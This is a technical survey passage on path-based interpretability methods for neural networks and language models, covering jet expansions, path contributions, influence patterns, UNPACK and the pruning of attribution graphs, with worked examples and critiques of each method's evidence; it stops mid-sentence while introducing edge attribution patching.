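The central lemma splits a jet at a sum into jets at the parts. For parts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with sum $\bar{x}$, and weights $w_i$ that are not negative and add up to 1,

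$$J^k f(\bar{x}) \approx w_1\, J^k f(x_1) + \dots + w_N\, J^k f(x_N).$$

The error is of order $r^{k+1}$, where $r$ is the largest of the weighted distances $w_i\,\|x_i - \bar{x}\|$.

The proof starts from the fact that the weights add up to 1, so $f(y) = \sum_i w_i f(y)$ for any $y$. We then replace each copy of $f(y)$ with its Taylor series around a different part $x_i$ and set $y = \bar{x}$. The remaining error comes from truncating the series.

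This error depends on how far each part is from the sum. With two parts, the distance from the first to the sum is the length of the second. By the lemma, the error is therefore small if one part is much longer than the other and gets nearly all the weight, or if both parts are short. Two long parts of similar length can give a large error.

The example below uses the parts 1 and 2 with equal weights and evaluates the jets at their sum, 3. One function squares its input, and the other takes the reciprocal of its input, much as normalization divides by a vector's scale.

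| Order of the jets | Estimate of 3² = 9 | Estimate of 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 6.5 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 9 | −2.34 |

Second-order jets are exact for the square, but for the reciprocal the estimate gets worse with every order, because the Taylor series of $1/x$ around 1 diverges at $x = 3$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder generally doesn't vanish at higher orders, since the user chooses the base points. They describe jet expansions as a way to rewrite a computation, not to approximate it.

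### From two blocks to the whole model

Take a network with two blocks $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, followed by a decoder that consists of the final normalization and the unembedding. Let $x_0$ be the embedding and $x_1 = \gamma_1(x_0)$ the first block's output. The second block acts on $x_0 + x_1$, so the lemma splits its output into $w_0 J^k\gamma_2(x_0)$ and $w_1 J^k\gamma_2(x_1)$. The decoder now receives four parts, and a second use of the lemma, with new weights $v_0$ to $v_3$, splits the logits into four paths. With 0-jets these are:

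| Path | Term |
|---|---|
| Direct path | $v_0\,\text{Dec}(x_0)$ |
| Block 1 only | $v_1\,\text{Dec}(\gamma_1(x_0))$ |
| Block 2 only | $v_2\,\text{Dec}(w_0\,\gamma_2(x_0))$ |
| Both blocks | $v_3\,\text{Dec}(w_1\,\gamma_2(\gamma_1(x_0)))$ |

The last row contains $\gamma_2(\gamma_1(x_0))$, as the LessWrong formula would. Here a remainder accounts for the difference between the sum of the four terms and the true logits.

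For deeper networks, the algorithm repeats the same step at each block. It takes a list of base points, forms the weighted jets of the block and of the skip connection at each point, and subtracts their sum from the true stream to get the remainder. The resulting terms can serve as base points for the next block. Expanding at every block gives $2^L$ paths, but one can also isolate a few paths and leave the rest in the remainder. Chen and colleagues showed in the 2024 version of their paper that if all blocks and the decoder are linear, the remainder is zero for any order of at least 1, and the result is the ordinary path expansion.

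The remainder is defined as the true output minus the sum of the paths, so the expansion is exact for any choice of base points and weights, even a poor one. The size of the remainder is therefore the first thing to check when someone claims that the paths account for a model's output.

Another difficulty is that the terms depend on the chosen weights. From order 1 onwards, each jet acts on the full stream, so the term for one part also includes the effects of the others. Chen and colleagues prove that first-order jets can reproduce a ReLU exactly. For example, if the parts are 3 and 1, the tangent at either part gives 4 at the sum, so any two weights that add up to 1 reproduce the output. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give terms of 3.6 and 0.4, and swapping the weights swaps the terms. The active-path formula gives 3 and 1 without a choice of weights. Chen and colleagues list among their method's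 limitations that the expansion is not unique and that the remainder depends on the chosen order and weights.

### How closely jets match the logits

The logit lens, a common way to look inside a model, applies the decoder to the stream at an intermediate layer as if that layer were the last. This is a 0-jet of the decoder at that layer's stream. Chen and colleagues extend the lens to higher orders and define a "joint" lens that takes each block's output as a separate base point.

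On the text "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer", the ordinary logit lens fails for GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open language model. After each of the first 20 blocks, the top token at all eight positions is "Supporters". With first-order jets, five of the eight top tokens already match the model's final predictions after the first block. Chen and colleagues suggest that the higher order traces indirect effects of early layers. But the first-order lens computes

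$$\text{Dec}(h_\ell) + \text{Dec}'(h_\ell)\,(h_L - h_\ell),$$

which contains the final stream $h_L$. Some of the agreement is built in, and it doesn't show that the information was present after one block.

The researchers measured the remainder by the cosine similarity between the model's logits and the sum of the paths. Across 100 sentences, the similarity was often between 0.85 and 1 for two sizes of GPT-2 and for GPT-Neo 2.7B. In the best example, a first-order joint lens on GPT-Neo had a similarity of 0.993 and the right top token at all eight positions. They left out one second-order lens on GPT-2 Large because its similarity was low. Some of the results use weights optimized to match the model's output on the sentence being analyzed.

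Chen and colleagues chose cosine similarity because the plain difference between two sets of logits depends heavily on the input and on the scale of the activations. However, cosine similarity can be high even when errors change the predictions. For the smallest GPT-2, a first-order joint lens had a similarity of 1.000, yet only one of its eight top tokens was correct. A large offset shared by all the logits would explain this. For example, the logits (−100, −101, −102) and (−102, −101, −100) rank three tokens in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Subtracting each set's mean logit first, which doesn't affect the probabilities, would give −1.

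### Token tables from the weights

Jets also extend the direct path's vocabulary table to paths through MLPs. If a path doesn't go through attention, its term depends only on the current token. Feeding every token's embedding straight into a chosen MLP and applying the decoder to its output therefore gives a score for every pair of current and next tokens. Chen and colleagues call these scores jet bigrams, and computing them requires no text. A path through one attention layer similarly gives a table of token triples.

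As Chen and colleagues expect, the remainder is large for these tables because a language model does far more than predict the next token from the current one. They compare the tables to a few frequencies of a Fourier transform, which can be informative about a signal without reproducing it.

Some tables suggest a role for a component. In both OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B, for example, certain MLPs favour adding "-ing" to the current token. Removing such an MLP lowered the relevant logit by 14.61 in Llama-2-7B and by 0.58 in OLMo-7B. For attention heads in OLMo's first layer, the drops ranged from 0.0001 to 0.157. The smallest drops are almost no evidence of any role. The largest fit the proposed roles, but removing an early MLP can disrupt many predictions at once, so a drop in one logit doesn't show that the MLP specializes in it.

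Comparing bigram tables can show how further training changed a model. The top 1,000 bigrams of a version of Llama-2 trained further on Python code include "\*\*" followed by "kwargs", a common Python expression.

Chen and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which was trained on human feedback partly to avoid harmful answers. They added up the probabilities that the bigram tables assign to toxic word pairs from a fixed list. The total was 0.03445 for the original model and 0.03377 for the chat version, a drop of about 2 percent. On ToxiGen, a standard toxicity benchmark, the score fell from 21.25 to 0.

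They conclude that the training masked the toxic knowledge rather than erasing it. The bigram totals only partly support this. A small change in the total could mean that the training barely altered any of these short paths, toxic or not. The tables also leave out attention, so they can't show whether the chat model suppresses toxic continuations in context. Prompts written to provoke toxic text give better evidence. The toxicity rate fell only from 88 to 84 percent on the hardest prompts and stayed at 64 percent on the medium ones.

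## Scoring individual paths and finding the strongest

The terms of a jet expansion depend on weights that the user chooses. Derivatives offer a way to score paths without such weights, because the chain rule already splits a gradient into paths. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, write the derivative of an output $y$ with respect to an input $x$ as

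$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \sum_{p\,:\,x \to y}\;\prod_{(u \to v)\,\in\,p} \frac{\partial v}{\partial u}.$$

We multiply the local derivatives along each path from $x$ to $y$, then add up the products. Training software computes the same sum without listing any paths. It works backwards from the output, adds up the products that meet at each component, and reuses that total for everything upstream, so its running time grows only with the number of edges.

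These products add up to the slope of the output, not to the output itself. In the earlier example of $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the slope times the input was 18 instead of 9, because the slope is 6 only at the end of the way from 0 to 3 and smaller everywhere before. Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, averages the slope along the way:

$$3\int_0^1 2\,(3\alpha)\,d\alpha = 9.$$

### Contributions that add up to the output

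Liu and colleagues apply this idea to each path separately, in a method they call Complete Path Contribution. We choose a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and move from it to the actual input $x$ in a straight line, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. Let $A^l_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, where layer 0 is the input and layer $L$ the output, and let $\Delta_i$ be the total amount by which input $i$ changes along the line. Then

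$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_{n_0} \Delta_{n_0} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^0_{n_0}}\, d\alpha = \sum_{n_0, \dots, n_L} \Delta_{n_0} \int_0^1 \prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\partial A^l_{n_l}}{\partial A^{l-1}_{n_{l-1}}}\, d\alpha.$$

The first step uses Integrated Gradients, and the second applies the chain rule and moves its sum outside the integral. Each term on the right is the contribution of one path, and these contributions add up to the exact change in the output.

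Liu and colleagues illustrate the formula with a network that computes $d = a + b - c$, where $c = ab$ is a hidden neuron. The inputs are $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the baseline is zero, and the output is 1.

| Path | Product of derivatives at $\alpha$ | Change in input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a \to d$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $a \to c \to d$ | $-\alpha$ | 2 | −1 |
| $b \to c \to d$ | $-2\alpha$ | 1 | −1 |
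| $b \to d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 1 |

Multiplying each input by its gradient at the endpoint would give 0 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, which add up to −1.

The formula splits the product $ab$ equally between $a$ and $b$ because both rise together along a straight line. If we instead raised $a$ first and then $b$, the path from $a$ through $c$ would contribute 0 and the path from $b$ would contribute −2. The total would still be 1, so completeness doesn't determine how to divide an interaction, as with the gate and content of a SwiGLU neuron.

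In a ReLU network without biases and with a baseline of zero, the contribution equals the path's term in the active-path formula, because scaling the input by a positive number changes no gate and so the derivatives are constant along the line. Biases make the two differ. For $\text{relu}(x - 1)$ at $x = 3$, the active-path formula gives 3 to the path from the input and −1 to the path from the bias. Along the line from 0 to 3, the bias keeps the gate off for the first third, so the input's path contributes $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$, and the bias has no path of its own.

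Adding up path contributions recovers several older measures:

| Paths included in the sum | Result |
|---|---|
| all that start at one input | the Integrated Gradients score of that input |
| all that pass through one neuron | the neuron's conductance, a measure from 2018 |
| all that use one connection | the contribution of that weight |
| all paths | the change in the output |

In the example, input $a$ contributes $2 - 1 = 1$ and neuron $c$ contributes $-1 - 1 = -2$. Input $b$ contributes 0 because its two paths cancel. If we sort a set of paths into groups that don't overlap, the groups' contributions add up to that of the whole set. Liu and colleagues call this property, which the table relies on, hierarchical completeness. In a network without skip connections, the neurons of one hidden layer already account for the full change in output, so adding the neurons of a second layer would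 count every path twice.

One can compute the contribution of a neuron or a larger part of the network without listing its paths. At each integration step, one runs an ordinary backward pass and sets the gradient to zero at the neurons and connections that the chosen paths are not allowed to pass through.

The scores depend on the baseline because they explain a change from one input to another. Liu and colleagues tested this on 16,384 paths from one neuron of a digit classifier to the output. When they replaced the black baseline with a gray image, a white one, or the average of all images, the lists of strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80 percent. But on a few images, nearly every path's score changed sign. The neuron's activation on those images lay between its values on the two baselines, so it rose from one baseline to the image and fell from the other.

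The number of integration steps matters less in small networks, where the lists of strongest paths from 64 steps matched those from 512 steps by more than 90 percent on most images. A vision transformer needed more steps. For one class of images, the contributions differed from the true change in output by 1.8 percent with 128 steps and by 0.2 percent with 512.

### Influence paths and influence patterns

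The formula dates from 2020, when Lu, Mardziel and colleagues derived it from the same two ingredients in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two definitions are mathematically equivalent. An LSTM is an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward, with gates that control what enters and leaves it. The 2020 paper examines how a plural subject leads the model to prefer a plural verb, as in "The boys behind the tree run".

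Lu and colleagues defined the output as the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. For the baseline, they replaced the subject's embedding with the average of its singular and plural embeddings, so that only grammatical number changed along the line from the baseline to the original embedding. The longest sentences had 41,561 paths, few enough to compute every one.

The same path made the largest positive contribution in all sentence types. It enters the second layer's memory at the subject and stays there until the verb. When the verb directly followed the subject, this path made up 33 to 47 percent of the total positive contribution. In the longest sentences, its share was 3 to 7 percent, whereas an equal split among all paths would have given it about 0.002 percent. Two of the layer's 650 neurons stood out within this path, and an earlier ablation study of the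 same model had identified the same two.

To test the path, the researchers replaced parts of the computation with their average values. When they kept only the path from the subject, accuracy was about 70 percent, compared with 87 to 96 percent for the full model. When they averaged the values on that path and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 51 to 55 percent, about the same as guessing. But the averaged values also lie on many other paths, so the test supports the general route more than this exact path.

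Listing every path is impossible for BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) counted at least $10^{11}$ paths for sentences of just over ten words. They therefore worked with patterns, which are lists of components that a path must pass through in order, with any components allowed in between. A pattern's influence is the sum of the influences of all paths that fit it, and we can compute it by multiplying the derivatives between neighbouring components on the list.

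The search begins with a pattern that contains only the input word and the output, so every path between them fits it. It then goes through the layers in order, trying every token position at each layer and keeping the one that gives the pattern the most influence. A second pass decides, for each layer, whether the path goes through one of the attention heads or skips attention. The result is a single path, found in about half a minute for most sentences.

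This search is greedy, so an early choice can rule out the strongest path. Lu and colleagues compared each result with 1,000 random patterns and found that it almost always had more influence than all of them. This check is weak because, with $10^{11}$ paths, a result could pass it and still rank below millions of others.

Skip connections made up 75.4 percent of the components on the paths the search found. In a six-layer model, such a path goes through only one or two attention heads. On grammar tasks, these paths carried 14 to 21 percent of the positive influence, although they made up less than two millionths of all paths. On film reviews, which used a larger model, they carried only 1 percent of the positive influence.

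The researchers also set everything outside the selected positions to zero. Accuracy on the grammar tasks was then 96 to 100 percent, and on one task it rose from 73 percent in the intact model to 99 percent. The rise suggests the test was partly circular. The selection included only words that favoured the correct answer, so zeroing the rest also removed the influences that had misled the model.

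### Why summing over inputs makes the search hard

For a single input without integration, a path's score is one product. The earlier part of a path multiplies every continuation from a neuron by the same number, so the best continuation is the same for every path that reaches that neuron. We can therefore work backwards from the output and keep only the largest absolute product at each neuron.

Du and colleagues do nearly this by running backpropagation with a maximum in place of the sum, which takes time proportional to the number of edges. However, they look for the largest signed product, which this method can miss when a derivative is negative. If two continuations have products of 2 and 3 and the edge before them has a derivative of −1, the larger full product is −2, but the method keeps the 3 and returns −3. Using absolute values, which they mention as a variant, avoids the problem.

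They applied the method to a six-layer BERT on 670 sentences. The strongest path from the subject ran mostly along skip connections until the last layer, where it entered attention, usually through the keys. This agrees with the influence patterns, though both studies used BERT models of the same size on the same kind of task.

The shortcut of storing one best continuation per neuron fails once we add up a path's products over several inputs or integration steps, because the best continuation then depends on the path so far. Suppose we score paths by their total over two images, and a path can continue from some neuron through C, which is on only for the first image, or through D, which is on only for the second. C is the better continuation if the path so far has products of 4 and 1 on the two images, but D is better if the products are 1 and 4.

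A result in *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* (de Campos, 2010) suggests that no method will remove this difficulty in general. The paper studies how to find the most probable combination of several observations that share one hidden cause. The probability of a combination is a sum over possible causes, and each term is a product with one factor per observation. A path's score has the same form, with images or integration steps as the causes and the neuron chosen in each layer as an observation.

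De Campos proved that the problem is NP-hard when the number of possible causes can grow. A path search that was fast for every table of local derivatives could therefore also be used to quickly solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. A trained network's derivatives may be easier to search than the worst case.

### Searching with upper bounds

Liu and colleagues find the $k$ strongest paths exactly, but their method has no guarantee on its running time. It organizes the paths as a tree. The root stands for all paths, and the tree branches first on the choice of input, then on the choice of neuron in the first layer, and so on. Each node is a prefix, the beginning of a path, and stands for all paths that start that way.

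For a prefix that ends at neuron $i$, let $v_t$ be the product so far at integration step $t$, including the step's weight and the change in the input. Let $R_i(t)$ be the largest absolute product that any continuation from $i$ has at that step. Then no path with this prefix can have an absolute contribution larger than

$$\sum_t |v_t|\,R_i(t).$$

We compute the values $R_i(t)$ with one backward pass per step, using absolute values and taking a maximum instead of the sum. This works because the bound treats each step separately. If we add up contributions over several images, each image adds more steps.

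The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Put the root in a queue that always returns the entry with the largest value.
2. Take out the top entry. If it is a prefix, extend it by every possible next neuron and put the results back with their bounds.
3. If an extension completes a path, put it back with its exact absolute contribution instead of a bound.
4. If the top entry is a complete path, return it as the next strongest. Stop after $k$ paths.

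The first complete path to reach the top of the queue is the strongest. Every other path is either in the queue with its exact value or starts with a prefix in the queue, and none of those values or bounds is larger.

A small network shows why the bounds matter. It has one input, neurons A, B and E in its first layer, C and D in its second, and one output. As before, C is on only for the first image and D only for the second.

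| Path | First image | Second image | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A, D | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B, C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, D | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| E, C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E, D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bound for A is $4 + 4 = 8$, which is too high because no single path contributes on both images. The bounds for B and E are $6 + 0.6 = 6.6$ and $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. The search extends A first and puts its two paths back with a value of 4 each. B then has the highest value, so the search extends it and puts back its paths with values of 6 and 0.6. The path through B and C now has the highest value, 6, so the search returns it without examining the paths through E.

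A greedy search would miss the strongest path here. It would choose A, because the paths through A add up to 8 and those through B to only 5.4, and end with a path that contributes 4.

### How far the search scales

The largest network Liu and colleagues tried was the digit classifier with 12 hidden layers and about $1.5 \times 10^{28}$ paths. The search found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop. In all their tests, the running time at first grew more slowly than $k$ and became roughly proportional to it as $k$ approached 100,000. It grew about linearly with layer width, but faster than linearly with depth.

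Memory is the tighter limit. The 12-layer search needed 80 gigabytes on a machine with 36, so it had to move data to disk. A version that uses less memory keeps one queue entry for a path's most promising extension and one for all the other extensions. In a smaller network this cut the queue from 3.7 million entries to about 200,000, but across all tests it made the search 1.8 to 12 times slower. For GPT-2, storing the derivatives between pairs of neurons would alone take 2.5 terabytes. Treating each attention head as one unit would reduce the number of paths but make the bounds harder to compute, because each unit would contain many neurons.

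The search provided a check on the method of picking important components and then joining them into paths. In a three-layer classifier, keeping the most important connections in each layer meant listing about 100 times as many paths as requested to find all the strongest ones. Keeping the most important neurons instead meant listing about 10,000 times as many.

In the same classifier, fewer than 0.1 percent of the paths accounted for half of the output, compared with about 1 percent of the connections in a layer or nearly 10 percent of the neurons. Liu and colleagues conclude that the computation is sparser at the level of paths, which is true as a share of the total. But the network has 1.6 billion paths and only 128 neurons per layer, so a person reading the explanation would have a much shorter list with neurons, about 13 per layer compared with up to 1.6 million paths.

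### UNPACK: passing credit backward

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) scores paths in transformers without derivatives or a baseline. Its method, UNPACK, uses the activations from one ordinary run and treats each component as a lookup that selects among a set of vectors. A head uses its attention weights to select among the value vectors at different positions. An MLP uses its neurons' activations to select among the columns of its output matrix, one per neuron.

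UNPACK holds these selections fixed and divides the target token's logit in four steps:

1. Give each component credit equal to its direct contribution to the logit, measured relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.
2. Divide a component's credit among the positions or neurons it selected, according to how much each added to the output.
3. Divide each of those shares among the earlier components that produced it. For a neuron, these are the components that contributed to its input. For a head, one third of the credit follows the query, one third the key and one third the value.
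4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

UNPACK also gives credit to the components that determined the attention weights, because step 3 splits the attention scores into their path terms. The equal thirds are a choice, as are the weights of one half and two quarters in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*.

UNPACK also has to handle positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 3 and −2, dividing a credit of 1 in proportion would give them 3 and −2, and repeating this over many layers would produce enormous numbers. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. Here it divides by 4 instead of 1, so the neurons get 0.75 and −0.5. Those shares add up to only 0.25, and the rest of the credit is lost.

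This limit applies whenever the smaller side is more than one ninth of the larger, so the path scores won't generally add up to the logit. But the method does worse without it. A test on 15 prompts checked whether deleting highly credited tokens lowers the probability of the prediction faster than deleting the others. The method passed on all 15 with the limit, but on only 53 percent without it, which is about the rate of a random ranking.

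UNPACK drops any credit smaller than $10^{-3}$ when it lists individual paths. If each step divided the credit evenly among 11 components, a path would fall below this threshold after three steps. A separate calculation, which drops nothing, gives the totals for each input token. Chen, Plaat and van Stein warn that the listing can miss weak paths in deeper models, and there is no bound on the total credit of the dropped paths.

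### How UNPACK compares with ablation and known circuits

The researchers first tested how well they could predict the effect of cutting one component off from later ones. For each component, they measured how strongly its output affected the scores in later attention heads and, separately, the inputs of later MLPs. They then subtracted its output from the inputs of the later heads or MLPs and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

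The two rankings agreed well in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Among components in the same layer, the average rank correlation was between 0.72 and 0.86 for attention and between 0.86 and 0.96 for MLPs. These measurements come before any credit passes backward, so they support UNPACK's scores for connections between components but don't test its path scores.

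Better evidence for the paths comes from GPT-2 on the task of choosing the correct one of two names. Wang and colleagues had used path patching to identify a 26-head circuit for this task. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, "S-inhibition" heads pass this information on, and "name mover" heads copy the other name to the output. UNPACK can start from any component instead of the logit, so the researchers testing it started at the receiving heads of each known connection and ranked the earlier heads by credit across 100 prompts.

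| Connection | Enters through | Median rank of the best-placed sender | Prompts and heads where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads | value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | key | 3 | 98% |

The method also separated the three inputs of a head. For the key input of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 10 and appeared in only 48 percent of cases.

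Results were similar but less clear for a circuit that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each of four known connections, at least one of the expected senders had a median rank in the top four. This criterion is generous because a group counts as found if only one member ranks high. In one group of six heads, the best had rank 2 and the worst rank 31.

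All these ranks exclude heads in the first layer (layer 0 in the paper). Including them changes the ranks in the table to 3, 1, 5 and 7. When the researchers started at the name movers, the five strongest first-layer heads together got about 55 percent of the credit given to attention heads, while the strongest S-inhibition head got 1.5 percent.

To test whether the first layer was doing something specific to the task, Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran the method on matched prompts with three different names, each used once. Heads from the known circuit dropped out of the rankings much more often on these prompts, by 30 to 70 percentage points in the third to seventh layers. First-layer heads hardly changed, and the same five got about 61 percent of the credit, slightly more than on the original task.

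The researchers suggest that first-layer components act like a bias, contributing to every prompt whatever the task. That fits the data, but these components still matter, since cutting early components off from later MLPs did some of the greatest damage to predictions in the Pythia models. UNPACK may also favour them because, after the first step, it gives credit for producing a component's whole output, including parts that had no effect on the logit. An early head that supplies most of a later head's input on every text will therefore get most of the credit, even if the answer depends on a small part that another head added.

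The ranking for the original prompts is not enough to tell the two kinds of component apart. The comparison needs a nearly identical prompt that doesn't require the task, and Chen, Plaat and van Stein had no such prompt for the sentences about years.

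## Pruning a graph of edges without listing its paths

Most methods for finding circuits in language models score edges instead of paths. The usual graph of GPT-2 has only 32,491 edges, and removing one removes every path through it. The total over all paths between two components is also easy to compute without listing the paths.

### The matrix sum over all paths

Take an acyclic graph, in which no path returns to its starting point. Let $A_{ts}$ be the weight of the edge from node $s$ to node $t$, or 0 if there is no such edge, and let the strength of a path be the product of its edge weights. Then the entry

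$$(A^2)_{ts} = \sum_u A_{tu} A_{us}$$

adds up the strengths of all two-edge paths from $s$ to $t$. In the same way, $A^3$ contains the sums over three-edge paths, so the total over paths of every length is $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$

In a graph with $n$ nodes, no path has more than $n-1$ edges, so $A^n = 0$ and the series ends. Multiplying out gives

$$(I - A)(I + A + \dots + A^{n-1}) = I - A^n = I, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

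*SCAN* (2026), which presents a method for editing what a language model knows, states this formula for matrices with a norm below 1. A graph with loops needs a condition like this for the series to converge, but on an acyclic graph the series converges however large the weights are.

Suppose a graph has a token T, two features F and G, and a logit L. With the nodes in that order,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 2&0&0&0\\ 1&3&0&0\\ 0&1&0.5&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

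| From and to | One edge | Two edges | Three edges | Total in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T to F | 2 | | | 2 |
| T to G | 1 | 6 | | 7 |
| F to G | 3 | | | 3 |
| F to L | 1 | 1.5 | | 2.5 |
| G to L | 0.5 | | | 0.5 |
| T to L | | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

We can also compute how much of the total passes through each edge. For the edge from F to G, we multiply the total from T to F, the edge's weight, and the total from G to L, which gives $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$. The paths that use the edge from T to F add up to $2 \times 2.5 = 5$, so removing that edge leaves only 0.5 of the 5.5. The five edge totals add up to 14 rather than 5.5 because each path is counted once for every edge it uses.

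Paths that share edges don't distort the total in $B$. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that signed contributions along different paths add, so overlaps need no special treatment. The effects of ablations don't add in this way. Abnar and Zuidema had earlier worried about overlaps when they combined attention weights across layers, and one of their solutions was to compute a maximum flow through the graph.

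### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses the matrix sum to prune graphs of features. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to approximate a model's MLPs using features, few of which are active at a time. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

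For a given prompt, the method freezes the attention patterns and normalization scales, and adds back as a constant whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The resulting model's output exactly matches the original's. Its graph has four kinds of nodes: active features, token embeddings, reconstruction errors and output logits. The weight of an edge is the source's activation times its linear effect on the target, and a feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the activation threshold.

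The model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The main paths in its graph start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote each word's first letter, and meet at features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend, an effect this graph leaves out.

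Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To rank them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the total for the edge's target node, so each node's incoming weights add up to 1. They then compute $B$ from this matrix. A node's influence is its entry in $B$ for the logit. If there are several logits, they average the node's entries, weighting each by its logit's probability.

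In the four-node example, let T be 1. Then F is 2, G is 7 and L is 5.5. G gets one seventh of its input from T and the rest from F, while L gets 36 percent from F and 64 percent from G. The influence of G on L is therefore 0.64, and that of F is $0.36 + 0.64 \times \tfrac{6}{7} = 0.91$. This equals 5/5.5, the share of the output that arrives on paths through F, because every weight is positive. If the edge from G to L had a weight of −0.5, the output would be −1.5 but the influences would be the same.

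Pruning then has two steps:

1. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until they account for 80 percent of the summed influence.
2. Recompute the influences on the smaller graph. Score each edge by its normalized weight times its target's influence, and keep the top edges until they account for 98 percent of the summed scores.

In the example, the edge from T to G accounts for 3.6 percent of the summed edge scores. A threshold of 98 percent would keep it, but a threshold of 95 percent would drop it.

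A path adds to the influence of every node it passes through, so these percentages are not shares of the output. The influences of T, F and G add up to 2.55. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable, and they note that the thresholds correspond only very roughly to the influence lost.

### How much survives pruning

With the default thresholds, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. For one prompt with another acronym, the node threshold had these effects:

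| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by influence, that comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only the influence that flows from the input tokens to the logits through features, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. Both scores measure influence inside the graph, so they don't show whether the model would still give its answer with only the surviving nodes.

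There is better evidence for ranking by influence. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature over 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences. Influence also predicted effects on the model's output better than the direct edge to the logit did, so the longer paths in the sum add information.

Stopping the series at $A^\ell$ gives the influence of paths with at most $\ell$ edges, which Ameisen and colleagues use to measure path length. In one comparison, the average path had 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven edges between features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged this chain into features of the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read,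 but it could hide steps the model takes.

### Changes to the method since 2025

Kamath and colleagues point out that an edge between distant features can stand for so many paths through attention heads that dividing its weight among them is impractical. To avoid this, in July 2025 they put features at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, and its weight splits into one term per head. They combine this with their expansion of attention scores to explain why those heads attended where they did. However, edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

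Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for interpretability research, has since announced a public tool for graphs with attention features, together with the tool's developers at OpenMOSS. The pruning has changed little. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still uses thresholds of 80 and 98 percent, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same matrix and two steps to diffusion models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which builds graphs of tokens and layers, instead keeps a fixed share of the absolute weight between each pair of layers, so that layers with large values don't crowd out the rest. This can leave the graph disconnected, with edges that no longer lie on any path to the output.

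The thresholds matter a great deal. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned the same graph with three settings:

| Node and edge thresholds | Edges kept | Share of influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.95 | 625 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 and 0.98 | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 25,478 | 0.93 |

Parekh proposes to trust only the edges that survive every setting. In this run, those were the 625 edges of the smallest graph. They retained more influence than the 625 highest-scoring edges from the largest graph, which retained 0.73, probably because choosing edges one at a time keeps some whose neighbours on the path are missing, while removing nodes first leaves more of the surviving paths whole.

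### Other ways to choose edges

Older methods score each edge by how the model's output changes when they alter that edge. ACDC (2023) goes through the graph and replaces the value each edge carries with its value on an altered prompt. If the output stays within a set tolerance, ACDC removes the edge permanently. ACDC recovered known circuits, but Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that it needs a forward pass for every candidate edge.

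Edge attribution patching, also from 2023, estimates all these effects at once with derivatives:

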